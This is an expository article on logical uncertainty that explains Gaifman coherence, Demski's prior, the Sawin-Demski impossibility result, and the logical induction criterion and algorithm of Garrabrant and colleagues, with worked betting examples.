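# Logical inductors, probabilistic proofs and heuristic arguments under logical uncertainty

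## Why ordinary probability theory cannot describe doubt about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from known facts, such as the output of a known program that nobody has run. Mathematicians act on it when they call the Riemann hypothesis probably true or choose which problem to attack, but standard probability theory cannot represent it, even for a single uncomputed digit of pi. Researchers have tried to fill this gap in different ways. A *logical inductor* is a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit against it. Computer scientists use proofs and estimates that rely on random choices and have a known chance of error. Number theorists have long guessed answers by assuming that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and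 recent work on *heuristic arguments* tries to make this practice formal.

### The 87,653rd digit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still be unsure of its output. For example, the input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see. This doubt is empirical. The observer has to look at the coin to resolve it, and Bayes' theorem prescribes how to revise beliefs afterwards. Alternatively, the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, which the observer has not worked out. This doubt is logical, and the observer can resolve it by thinking alone.

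Now let φ be the claim that this digit is a 7. If it is, then 1+1=2 implies φ in the logician's sense, in which an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Probability theory requires that whenever A implies B, B is at least as probable as A, so a reasoner who obeys the theory must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, then φ implies 1+1=3, so φ can be no more probable than 1+1=3. In both cases, the theory rules out the 10 percent probability that any sensible person would give φ before doing the computation.

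Several people have replied that the rule should apply only to those who know of the implication. This reply has problems of its own, which are easier to see with a few notions from logic.

### What coherence demands

A *formal theory* is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving further sentences from them. A sentence derived this way is a *theorem*, a sentence whose negation is a theorem is refutable, and a sentence that is neither is *independent* of the theory. The usual example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, including the principle of mathematical induction. If its axioms are true, the sentence stating its own consistency is independent of it. Peano arithmetic can also express claims about computer programs. If a program halts with output x, Peano arithmetic proves that it does, since a step-by-step record of the run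 serves as a proof. A program can list all the theorems of Peano arithmetic by working through every possible proof in turn, but no program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is a theorem.

Haim Gaifman extended probability to this setting in 1964. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) calls a function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 *coherent* if it gives every theorem probability 1 and if P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true. The rule about implication follows from this definition. If the theory proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and not-ψ exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not-ψ) is at most 1. Since P(not-ψ) is 1 − P(ψ), P(φ) is at most P(ψ). Gaifman showed that every coherent P is a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways of settling every sentence as true or false. An independent sentence can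 have a probability such as 0.3 because it is true in some of these and false in others, but a claim about the digit of pi has the same truth value in all of them, so its probability must be 0 or 1.

A coherent reasoner is thus *logically omniscient*, meaning that it already knows every consequence of what it knows. According to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), almost all formal theories of intelligence assume this. Real reasoners fall far short of it. Gaifman's example is Mersenne, who believed that $2^{67}-1$ is prime, a claim disproved in 1903. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication and primes, this error implied that 0 = 1, yet nobody would conclude that Mersenne reasoned badly about everything.

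The usual defence of the probability laws is the *Dutch book argument* of Ramsey and de Finetti. It treats a probability as the price at which a person will buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. Someone who prices "rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow" at 60 cents each will pay 1.20 dollars for the pair and collect one dollar whatever the weather. A set of bets that loses in every possible case is a Dutch book, and only prices that obey the laws are safe from one. In mathematics, this argument would rule out even reasonable doubt. A digit of pi has only one logically possible value, so if someone prices the ticket for "this digit is 7" at 10 cents, a bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 7 can buy the ticket and be certain of a 90-cent profit. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with observing in 1990 that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact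 that the reasoner lacks. Their proposal keeps the Dutch book idea but counts only bettors with limited computing power.

### Good, Savage and Hacking

The statistician I. J. Good was among the first to see the difficulty. *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good 1950), which has a short section on degrees of belief in mathematical theorems, calls a body of beliefs reasonable if no contradiction emerges when it is submitted to logic and probability theory together. Good proposed to treat a body of beliefs as reasonable until a contradiction is found. If the definition means that no contradiction could ever emerge, it demands omniscience, but if it means only that none has emerged so far, a reasoner who has done no thinking at all satisfies it. The later problem is to find a standard between these two readings.

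*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1967) starts from Leonard Savage's complaint that probability theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of pi to compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked for an extension of the theory that accounts for the cost of thinking. He also held that, lacking anything better, one should go by how often similar claims are true, which gives a one in ten probability that a remote digit of pi has any given value.

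Hacking loosened the laws so that an implication constrains a person's probabilities only once that person has established it. This removes the absurdity about 1+1=2. But, as Garrabrant and colleagues object, it gives no guidance before the proof, which is the only time the probability is useful. If one person puts 90 percent on a 7 and another puts 10 percent on it, neither breaks the loosened laws until one of them does the calculation.

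### A random theory, and what its limit leaves open

Coherence is out of reach on any given day, so another approach requires it only in the limit. A program gives every sentence a probability on day 1, another on day 2 and so on, and these probabilities must converge to a coherent P. Demski (2012) showed in *Logical Prior Probability* that such programs exist. His construction builds a theory at random, one sentence at a time. A simple random grammar produces the sentences, so short ones are more likely than long ones. The process discards any sentence that contradicts those already accepted, and it continues forever. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the resulting infinite list.

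This process obeys the laws because it adds a sentence only if it is consistent with those already on the list. A provable sentence can never contradict a consistent list, so it is accepted whenever it is drawn, and since each draw has some chance of producing it, it is eventually added with probability 1. A refutable sentence is never added. If A is on the list and A implies B, then anything that rules out B is inconsistent with the list, so B is eventually added too. An independent sentence is added if it is drawn before anything that excludes it, which happens with some probability strictly between 0 and 1. To obtain beliefs about arithmetic, one starts with the axioms of Peano arithmetic on the list instead of an empty list.

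No program can carry out this recipe exactly, because no program can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. Demski's approximation works in rounds. In round t the program draws sentences as before, but after each draw it spends only time t searching for a contradiction, and removes the sentence if it finds one. The round ends when either the sentence of interest or its negation appears, and the program counts the round as a yes or a no. Every contradiction has a proof of some finite length, so the program accepts inconsistent lists less and less often as t grows, and the share of yes rounds approaches the probability the exact recipe would give. No general method can determine how many rounds it takes to come within, say, one percent.

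This plan disappoints because a guarantee about the limit implies almost nothing about the reasoner's beliefs on any particular day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a reasoner that gives every sentence probability 0, works through all proofs in order, and raises a sentence to 1 when it reaches a proof of it. In the limit it gives probability 1 to exactly the theorems, but it never makes a prediction. Garrabrant and colleagues give a more absurd example, in which a program can output only one number, but the reasoner gives 100 percent to both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" until the day it finishes running the program. Coherence in the limit permits this. Absurd beliefs can still persist right up to the proof even if the reasoner must be certain on day n of every theorem with a proof of length at most n, a condition that *Inductive Coherence*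 attributes to Demski.

*Inductive Coherence* addresses this by requiring the reasoner to recognize patterns before it has the proofs. The patterns are those that a program can produce in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, up to a constant factor. This is the usual mathematical stand-in for "feasible". Suppose that such a program writes out three sentences a day, and that for each day the theory proves that exactly one of the three is true, whether or not it can prove which one. Then the sum of the three probabilities on day n must tend to 1 as n grows, even if the lengths of the shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. It follows that if a polynomial-time program can list theorems, one each day, the reasoner's probability for the day's theorem must approach 1. This is a stronger requirement than coherence in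 the limit alone. It still does not yield Savage's probability of one in ten, because it constrains the sum of the probabilities for a digit's ten possible values but does not require those probabilities to be equal.

### Why a computable reasoner cannot generalise perfectly

Ideally, a reasoner's confidence in a universal claim would approach certainty as it saw more and more instances come out true. Demski says that his prior does not do this either. Gaifman proposed this as a requirement, and *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, built a stronger version in which the probability of "every x has the property" must equal the limit of the probabilities of "the first n cases have it". Will Sawin and Demski showed in July 2013 that meeting the requirement has a drawback. According to the abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's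 *New report* (2014), which announced their paper, a computable reasoner that converges on certainty about such claims, and is coherent in some modest ways, must give arbitrarily low limiting probability to some short true statements of the next level of complexity.

A Π₁ sentence has the form "for every x, P(x)", where a program can check P(x) for any given x. Goldbach's conjecture is one example. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that Q(x, y)", where a program can check Q(x, y) for any given x and y. The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it is the statement that for every number x there is a larger number y such that y and y + 2 are both prime.

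A self-referential argument shows why. The reasoner is an ordinary program, so arithmetic can express claims about it, and Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a sentence G equivalent to "for every day N there is a later day on which the probability of G is below 1 percent." This is a Π₂ sentence. If G is false, then from some day N onwards its probability stays at 1 percent or more. For that N, "on every day after N the probability of G is at least 1 percent" is a true Π₁ sentence, so the reasoner's belief in it converges to certainty. But that sentence implies that G is false, so the probability of G must converge to 0 and eventually fall below 1 percent, which is a contradiction. G is therefore true, which means that its probability falls below 1 percent on infinitely many days and its limit can be no higher than 1 percent. The same argument works with other thresholds, and replacing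 1 percent with 1/N makes the limit exactly 0.

So the reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false. This violates *non-dogmatism*, the requirement that no sentence should have probability 0 or 1 in the limit unless the theory refutes or proves it. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, computable approximation, coherence in the limit and Gaifman's requirement about Π₁ sentences cannot all hold together. If non-dogmatism is also required, even a very weak form of coherence is impossible. The conflict is worse for the condition of Hutter and colleagues. Peano arithmetic proves each instance of G by exhibiting the day in question, so their rule would give G probability 1, whereas the argument above allows at most 0.01, and therefore no program can approximate their distribution.

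At least one of these requirements must be dropped, and there is a fair case for dropping certainty about unproved generalisations. If a true Π₁ sentence has no proof, the theory is consistent with its negation, and some of Gaifman's consistent ways of settling every sentence make each instance you could name true and the generalisation false. A reasoner that keeps a little weight on those has made no logical mistake. Demski remarks that his prior's behaviour fits the semantics of first-order logic, but that it seems undesirable in other settings. Logical inductors also give up this certainty, and keep computability, coherence in the limit and non-dogmatism.

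### What the number could mean

So far a probability has been a *betting price*, the amount a reasoner would pay today for a ticket worth one dollar if the claim is true. This price depends on the reasoner and the time. Ten cents for a ticket that pays if the 87,653rd digit is a 7 is a good price for someone who has not computed the digit and a foolish one for someone who has. You show that a price is bad by making money from it.

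When a randomised test declares a large number prime, the probability attached to the verdict is an *error rate over random choices*. A number that is not prime passes one round of the standard test with probability at most 1/4, and twenty independent rounds with probability below one in a trillion. This bound is a theorem about the procedure and holds whatever anybody believes. The randomness comes from the tester's choices, not from the number being tested. The bound alone does not give the probability that this number is prime, because that also depends on how likely a prime was before the test.

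Someone can also reach a number by reasoning without proof, as when number theorists estimate how many twin primes there are below a given bound. I call such a number a *best guess from an argument*. Aaronson, in *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*, observes that for many mathematical statements we lack a proof but seem to have a fully convincing heuristic explanation. The best guess for the chance that the digit of pi in place 87,653 is 7 is one in ten, because nobody knows of any connection between that place and that value. This figure depends on the argument and doesn't require coin flips or anyone's willingness to bet. Someone who found such a connection would have a reason to change the figure without having computed the digit.

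## The logical induction criterion

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, summarizes the criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues as requiring that no polynomial-time trader who takes only bounded risks can make unbounded profits from the reasoner's prices. The difficulty is defining "risk" and "profit" exactly before anyone knows which sentences are true.

### Prices and proofs

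A share in a sentence φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. If the reasoner gives φ probability 0.75 on day n, anyone may buy shares of φ from it or sell them to it that day for 75 cents each. A *pricing* is a computable function that assigns every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1. A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings $P_1, P_2, P_3, \dots$, one for each day. The definition doesn't require sensible prices, so a market could charge 90 cents for φ and 90 cents for its negation forever.

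Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The reasoner fills in one column each day with its current beliefs, which may differ from what it could work out given more time. For example, most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of 37 ones is. The reasoner records a belief about such a sum each day, even if it hasn't counted yet.

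Proved sentences come from a separate *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$, where $D_n$ contains the sentences proved by step $n$. One can picture a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. A good market puts a high price on a theorem well before its proof arrives.

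### Worlds that the proofs have not ruled out

A trader's shares need a value even while most sentences are unsettled. Garrabrant and colleagues define a *world* as any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. Many worlds are nonsense, such as one in which "φ and ψ" is true but ψ is false. In a *propositionally consistent* world, the truth value of every compound sentence follows from the truth values of its parts by the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". The smallest parts are *prime* sentences, such as the equation 1+1=2 or a sentence that begins "there is an x such that", and they can have any truth values. The set $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ contains the propositionally consistent worlds in which every sentence of $D_n$ is true. These are the worlds that are still possible on day n.

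An open world may contain an undiscovered contradiction, although philosophers usually reserve the word "world" for something logically possible. Until the relevant proof arrives, the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 3 and a 4 in some open worlds, because a reasoner with limited time cannot yet tell that these worlds are impossible. A program can use a truth table to check a world against the finitely many sentences in $D_n$ and in a trader's portfolio. If the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that are inconsistent with Peano arithmetic, a logical inductor that uses it is called a logical inductor *over* Peano arithmetic.

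The truth-table check treats a quantified sentence as a single unit. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that the framework therefore gives no connection between "3 has the property" and "some number has the property". The check alone gives none, but Garrabrant and colleagues also require the deductive process to list the axioms of first-order logic among its theorems. The sentence "if 3 has the property, then some number has it" therefore eventually appears in $D_n$, and every open world satisfies it from that day on. The process adds such connections one at a time. It is harder to answer Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's further objection that the criterion takes a formal theory as given and offers no reason to trust that theory over another.

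### Orders that depend on prices

A simple order might be to buy 3 shares of φ and sell 2 shares of ψ. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30, the trader pays 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents. Traders may also let the quantities depend on the prices. A *trading strategy* for day n has the form

$$T_n = \xi_1\,(\phi_1 - \phi_1^{*n}) + \dots + \xi_k\,(\phi_k - \phi_k^{*n}).$$

Here $\phi_i^{*n}$ is the price of $\phi_i$ on day n, so each bracket represents one share of $\phi_i$ bought at the day-n price. The coefficient $\xi_i$ is the number of shares, and a negative number means a sale. Each coefficient is a formula built from rational numbers and the prices up to day n, using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two values, and 1/max(1, x), which is a form of division that never divides by zero. For example, max(0, $\phi^{*6} - \psi^{*7}$) gives the amount by which the price of φ on day 6 exceeds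 the price of ψ on day 7. If those prices are 50 and 20 cents, the coefficient is 0.3 shares, and if the price of ψ is higher, it is zero.

All such formulas are continuous, so a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. This continuity guarantees that stable prices exist.

A *trader* is a sequence $T_1, T_2, T_3, \dots$ with one trading strategy for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program writes out $T_n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The program only has to write the formula for $T_n$, not calculate the prices that go into it, which may take the market far longer.

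### Exploitation

To find a trader's net worth in a particular world, add up everything it has bought and sold, value each share at one dollar or nothing according to that world, and subtract what the trader paid. If $T_i[\phi]$ is the number of shares of φ that the trader bought on day i, and W(φ) is 1 or 0 according to whether φ is true in W, then the net worth on day n is

$$\sum_{i \le n} \sum_{\phi} T_i[\phi]\,\bigl(W(\phi) - P_i(\phi)\bigr).$$

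Suppose a trader buys 4 shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The trader pays a net $2.47. Once the deductive process has listed 1+1=2, the trader's net worth is 53 cents in worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 in worlds where it is false. Both figures remain *plausible* until someone proves or refutes the conjecture.

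A trader *exploits* a market, relative to the deductive process, if the set of the trader's plausible net worths is bounded below but not above. This set consists of the trader's net worth on each day $n$ in each world in $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets this criterion is a *logical inductor*.

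In the simplest case, a market charges 50 cents for a share of "1+1=2" every day, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 100, then by day 99 the trader has spent $49.50 and its shares are still worthless in some plausible world, so its lowest plausible net worth is −$49.50. On day 100 the proof rules out every such world. The trader's 100 shares, which cost $50, are now worth $100, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. Its losses never exceed $49.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

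To keep this trader's total profit bounded, the market has to raise its price towards a dollar fairly quickly. If the price on day n were 1/n below a dollar, the daily profits would shrink towards zero, but their sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … would still grow without limit.

Traders can also exploit a market without buying shares of any provable sentence. Let φ and ψ be sentences that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, although it does prove "φ or ψ". A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Its net worth is −$5 in worlds where both sentences are false, $5 where exactly one is true and $15 where both are true. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, worlds where both are false are no longer plausible, and the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world. If the market keeps offering these prices and the trader repeats the purchase every day,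 its lowest plausible net worth rises by $5 a day.

In this example, neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved, so no share ever pays out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh explain that the seemingly more natural rule, paying a dollar for a share only when a proof arrives, would create a market in provability. Shares of φ and ψ would both be worth nothing while a share of "φ or ψ" would be worth a dollar, and such prices cannot be probabilities. Valuing portfolios in open worlds avoids this problem. According to *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of the theory did the same with special arbitrage rules that let a trader exchange equal amounts of a sentence and its negation for cash.

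The last example involves no risk. "Not not φ" has the same truth value as φ in every propositionally consistent world, but a market might price φ at 40 cents and "not not φ" at 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that looks only at the two prices and trades a number of shares equal to their difference in dollars. It buys 0.1 shares of φ for 4 cents and sells 0.1 shares of "not not φ" for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel in every world, so the trader keeps 1 cent. A gap of d dollars makes it trade d shares and earn d² dollars, whichever sentence is more expensive. If the gap stayed at 10 cents, the trader would earn a dollar every hundred days, forever. The squares of the daily gaps in a logical inductor must therefore have a finite sum.

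### Why losses must be bounded

If unbounded gains were enough for exploitation, no market could meet the criterion. Take an independent sentence φ, which on every day is true in some open worlds and false in others. Let one trader buy a share of φ each day and another sell one. At a price of p dollars, the buyer gains 1 − p in worlds where φ is true and the seller gains p in worlds where φ is false. These gains add up to a dollar each day, so at least one trader's net worth grows without limit in some world. But if the price stays at 50 cents, each trader also loses 50 cents a day in the other worlds, so both have unbounded losses and neither exploits the market.

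The outcome changes if the price of φ drops to 1 cent, then to a tenth of a cent, then to a hundredth, and so on. From that point on, the buyer spends less than 1.2 cents in total, while each new share is worth a dollar in worlds where φ is true. The buyer therefore exploits the market, even though φ has no proof. The definition measures losses in the worst open world and gains in the best one, so a market whose prices approach certainty without grounds can be exploited.

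The requirement that losses be bounded also excludes traders that win every round but keep raising the stakes. Suppose that a price swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader buys 10 shares at the low price and sells them at the high price, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It is $2 ahead after the first round, $22 after the second and $222 after the third. But while it holds the 1,000 shares, its net worth in worlds where the sentence is false is −$378, and each new round makes this figure about ten times worse. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that such a trader does not exploit the market, because it does not keep track of its budget. A trader that never holds more than one share does exploit the market, because it earns 20 cents with each swing and never has more than 40 cents at risk.

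### Why net worth depends on the proofs so far

Judging a trader only by worlds consistent with the whole of Peano arithmetic, including proofs that nobody has found yet, would require identifying those worlds, which no program can do. A program can, however, check on any given day whether a trader might be in debt according to the proofs found so far. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that the market uses this check to determine whether a trade is within budget.

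The day's open worlds are also a fair measure of a trader's risk. For example, a program might produce a new theorem every day, with the proof of the nth theorem arriving on day $2^n$, while the market charges 50 cents for a share of each. A trader that buys one share of each day's theorem will eventually receive $1 for every share. But by day 1,000 it has spent $500 on 1,000 shares, and proofs have settled only nine of the theorems. In an open world where the other 991 are false, it is down $491. This loss keeps growing, so the trader does not exploit the market. A more patient trader that buys one share, waits for the proof and only then buys the next does exploit the market, because it gains 50 cents each time and never has more than 50 cents at stake.

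### Why traders have limited time

The traders must be limited in some way, because for any computable market over Peano arithmetic, some slower program exploits it. For each day n, Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a sentence χ equivalent to "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents". A program with enough time can compute this price by running the market's own calculation. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and the program buys a share; otherwise χ is false and it sells one. Either way, it gains at least 50 cents. After the deductive process has settled χ, the program repeats the trade on a later day.

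Any trader who can reproduce a market's calculations in time can therefore exploit it. The criterion limits traders to polynomial time but requires only that the market be computable. So a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic cannot run in polynomial time, because otherwise the trader just described would also run in polynomial time and could exploit it.

Polynomial time is a convenient but not essential choice, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* also remarks. It is convenient because a polynomial-time program can call another one as a subroutine and still run in polynomial time. A stricter limit, such as running time proportional to n², leaves fewer traders to guard against. A market that is safe from all polynomial-time traders is also safe from these, but a market that is safe only from the quadratic ones may miss patterns that take longer to compute. Garrabrant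 and colleagues say that stricter limits give "dumber" inductors that run faster. With linear-time traders, the market could be built the same way but would lose some of its good properties. With a looser limit, the market's prices have to reflect more patterns, and computing them takes longer because the traders are slower and more capable.

The same definitions work for any basic claims that are true or false, including non-mathematical ones such as the values of the bits in a webcam image, as long as some process reports on them over time.

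### How this weakens the ban on Dutch books

Under the Dutch book argument, a reasoner fails if a bookmaker can inflict a single sure loss, whatever the bookmaker knows. The logical induction criterion relaxes this standard by including only bookmakers whose bets a polynomial-time program can generate, and a reasoner fails it only if such a bookmaker's winnings have no limit.

The time limit alone would not be enough, because a trader's program can have the 87,653rd digit of pi written into it and so doesn't need to calculate it. If the digit is a 7 and the market price of that claim is 10 cents, the trader makes 90 cents on every share. If the market takes 1,000 days to correct the price, a trader that buys one share a day makes $900. The criterion allows this because the profit is finite. It would be violated only if the price stayed so far below a dollar that the trader's profit grew without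 limit.

The drawback of this tolerance is that the criterion does not cap the finite amount a reasoner may lose or set a date by which its prices must become sensible, so a logical inductor may hold absurd beliefs for its first million days. In another respect, the criterion is stricter than the traditional argument. A standard Dutch book exposes a conflict among prices offered at one time, whereas a trader can also profit from a price that keeps changing for no good reason.

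Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the criterion captures a portion of what it means to reason well about logical facts. Their main evidence is that many other desirable properties follow from it. They list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these, that it is computable and that no efficient bookmaker can exploit it. They prove that it also has ten of the others, including coherence in the limit, non-dogmatism and the one in ten probability that Savage wanted for a remote digit of pi.

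## The algorithm that builds a logical inductor, and what it costs

For any deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable market that no efficiently computable trader exploits, which shows that a program can meet the criterion. Protecting the market from a single trader is easy, because a subroutine called the *market maker* can read the trader's order formula before it sets the day's prices. The rest of the construction merges infinitely many traders into one. The *budgeter* limits how much a trader can lose, and the *trading firm* adds all efficient traders together.

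### Setting prices against one trader

Suppose a trader deals only in the sentence φ and buys 10(0.6 − p) shares when the price is p dollars. At 50 cents it buys one share and is 50 cents ahead in worlds where φ is true. At 80 cents it sells two shares and is $1.60 ahead in worlds where φ is false. At 60 cents it doesn't trade, so it gains nothing in any world. The market maker therefore sets the price at 60 cents.

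To show that such a price always exists, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that adjusts the price p by adding the number of shares T(p) that the trader orders, and then cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

$$\text{fix}(p) = \max(0, \min(1,\; p + T(p))).$$

The proof only needs a price that the rule leaves unchanged, so it doesn't matter that adding shares to a price makes no economic sense. In the example, the rule turns p into 6 − 9p before the cut-off, and this equals p only at 0.6. Applying the rule repeatedly would not find this price. Starting from 50 cents, the price would alternate between a dollar and zero forever.

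The proof instead uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous function from a cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. The cube has one dimension for each sentence the trader buys or sells, and each point in it is a list of prices. If there is only one sentence, the theorem reduces to the fact that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.

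If the rule leaves a price unchanged, the trader either orders nothing, buys at one dollar, or sells at zero. A share is always worth between zero and one dollar, so the trader can't gain in any world. For instance, if a trader buys one share of φ whatever the price, the market maker charges a dollar, even if φ is false.

The same method works for the trader from the previous section that buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other, in amounts equal to the price gap. If the prices are p and q, the rule adds q − p to the first and p − q to the second, which swaps them. The fixed points are therefore the pairs of equal prices. The market maker gives the two sentences the same price without using any fact about "not", because their equivalence is already built into the trader's formula.

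Fixed points may be irrational, but a market's prices must be rational. The market maker therefore accepts any prices at which the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n in any world. Because the order formula is continuous, some rational prices close to the fixed point meet this condition. The market maker tries finite lists of rational prices one by one until it finds one that works. It can check each list in finite time because only the truth values of the traded sentences matter. Sentences that aren't traded that day get a price of zero.

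For the trader that buys 10(0.6 − p) shares, any price between 50 and about 67 cents is good enough on day 1, when the tolerance is 50 cents. By day 10 the tolerance is about a tenth of a cent, and the price has to be between roughly 59.98 and 60.02 cents. Over all days, the trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar. This limit holds whatever the deductive process later proves, so the trader does not exploit the market. Statisticians had already used a similar idea, called defensive forecasting, to choose forecasts that a known betting strategy cannot beat.

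### A sentence about its own price

Brouwer's theorem fails for functions that jump, and the market maker would fail too if traders' formulas could jump. The sentence χ from the previous section is true exactly when its price that day is below 50 cents. A trader with a jump in its formula could buy one share of χ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents at any price. The adjustment rule would move every price below 50 cents to a dollar and every other price to zero, so it would leave no price unchanged.

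Now suppose the trader changes its order gradually as the price rises. It buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one share at 51 cents or more, and orders 50 − 100p shares in between, where p is the price in dollars. At exactly 50 cents it orders nothing, so the market maker can set the price there. At this price χ is false and its shares are worthless, but the trader makes no money because it isn't selling any. The trader could lower the price at which it orders nothing to 49.9 cents, so that it sells at 50. The market maker would then set the price at 49.9 cents, where χ is true and the trader again orders nothing.

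A continuous trader can distinguish prices only to a limited precision. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that the market needs a restriction of this kind to have accurate beliefs about itself, but that the restriction needn't be continuity. For example, a trader could submit a range of acceptable orders at each price. At exactly 50 cents, the trader with the jump would then accept anything from buying one share to selling one share, and the market maker could choose to trade zero shares.

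### Budgets

To handle all efficient traders at once, the algorithm gives each one a budget, adds them together and sets prices against the sum. The budgets are needed because one trader's losses can outweigh another's profits. Suppose the earlier trader exploits the market by buying a share of "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day, while another trader sells 1,000 shares every day. Even if the sum includes only a hundredth of the second trader's orders, it sells ten shares for every one it buys, so it loses money even though it includes an exploiter.

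The budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scales down the trader's orders so that its net worth never falls below −b in any open world, meaning any world that the proofs so far have not ruled out. For each open world W, let $N_W$ be the trader's net worth in W before today, and let $L_W$ be the amount that today's order would lose in W. The budgeter multiplies the order by

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{\max\bigl(1,\; L_W / (b + N_W)\bigr)}.$$

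The quantity $b + N_W$ is the money the trader has left in world W. If the day's loss would be smaller than this in every open world, the factor is 1 and the order goes through unchanged.

Suppose a trader has a budget of $5, and its earlier trades have left it $3 down in worlds where φ is false. It now orders 10 shares of φ at 40 cents each. The order would cost $4, but the trader has only $2 left in those worlds, so the budgeter halves the order to 5 shares. The budgeter also permanently blocks the trader from trading, starting the next day, because without the budgeter the trader would have been $7 down in an open world. The trader stays blocked even if a proof of φ arrives a day later.

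The budgeter runs before the market maker sets the day's prices, so it returns the factor as a formula in those prices rather than as a number. The formula must be continuous for the market maker to work, and it can be written using the operations allowed in a trading strategy.

Permanently stopping a trader doesn't weaken the final result. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so some budget is large enough that the budgeter never interferes with it. The copy of the trader with that budget makes the same trades, so it also exploits the market.

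### The trading firm

To add up all efficient traders, the algorithm first has to list them. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, each pair's trader runs its program for at most the number of steps the polynomial gives for n. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, the trader orders nothing that day. The list contains only efficient traders, and it includes all of them, because each one's program is paired with some polynomial that gives it enough time.

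The trading firm includes a copy of every trader k with every whole-number budget b, and gives that copy the weight $2^{-k-b}$. Its order on day n is

$$F_n = \sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\, B_n^{b,k},$$

where $B_n^{b,k}$ is the order of trader k after the budgeter has applied a budget of b dollars. Trader k joins the firm on day k, so only the first n traders matter on day n. The infinitely many budgets cause no trouble either. Beyond a certain size, which a program can compute, the budget exceeds anything the trader could have lost by that day. All copies with larger budgets therefore place the same order, and the firm can combine them into one.

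Each copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars. Weighted by the firm's shares, these losses add up to at most 2 dollars in any open world. Suppose that an efficient trader, trader k, exploits the market. Joining on day k instead of day 1 changes its total by only a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market, and so does its copy with some budget b. The firm owns a $2^{-k-b}$ share of that copy's winnings, and all its other copies together lose at most 2 dollars. The firm's winnings therefore have no limit either, and because its losses are bounded, it also exploits the market.

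Most prediction methods that combine many sources of advice take forecasts from experts and give more weight to the experts that were right. A trader doesn't have to forecast anything. The one that trades φ against "not not φ" profits without estimating whether φ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is one reason the framework works, because each trader can contribute a small piece of logical knowledge.

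### The complete algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues call the full algorithm LIA, for "logical induction algorithm". On day n it computes

$$\text{LIA}_n = \text{MarketMaker}_n\bigl(\text{TradingFirm}_n(\text{LIA}_{\le n-1}),\; \text{LIA}_{\le n-1}\bigr).$$

On day $n$, the algorithm runs the first $n$ trader programs, applies the budgets using the earlier prices and the proofs so far, and adds up the weighted orders. It then searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world, and these become the day's prices. The next day it repeats the process with one more trader.

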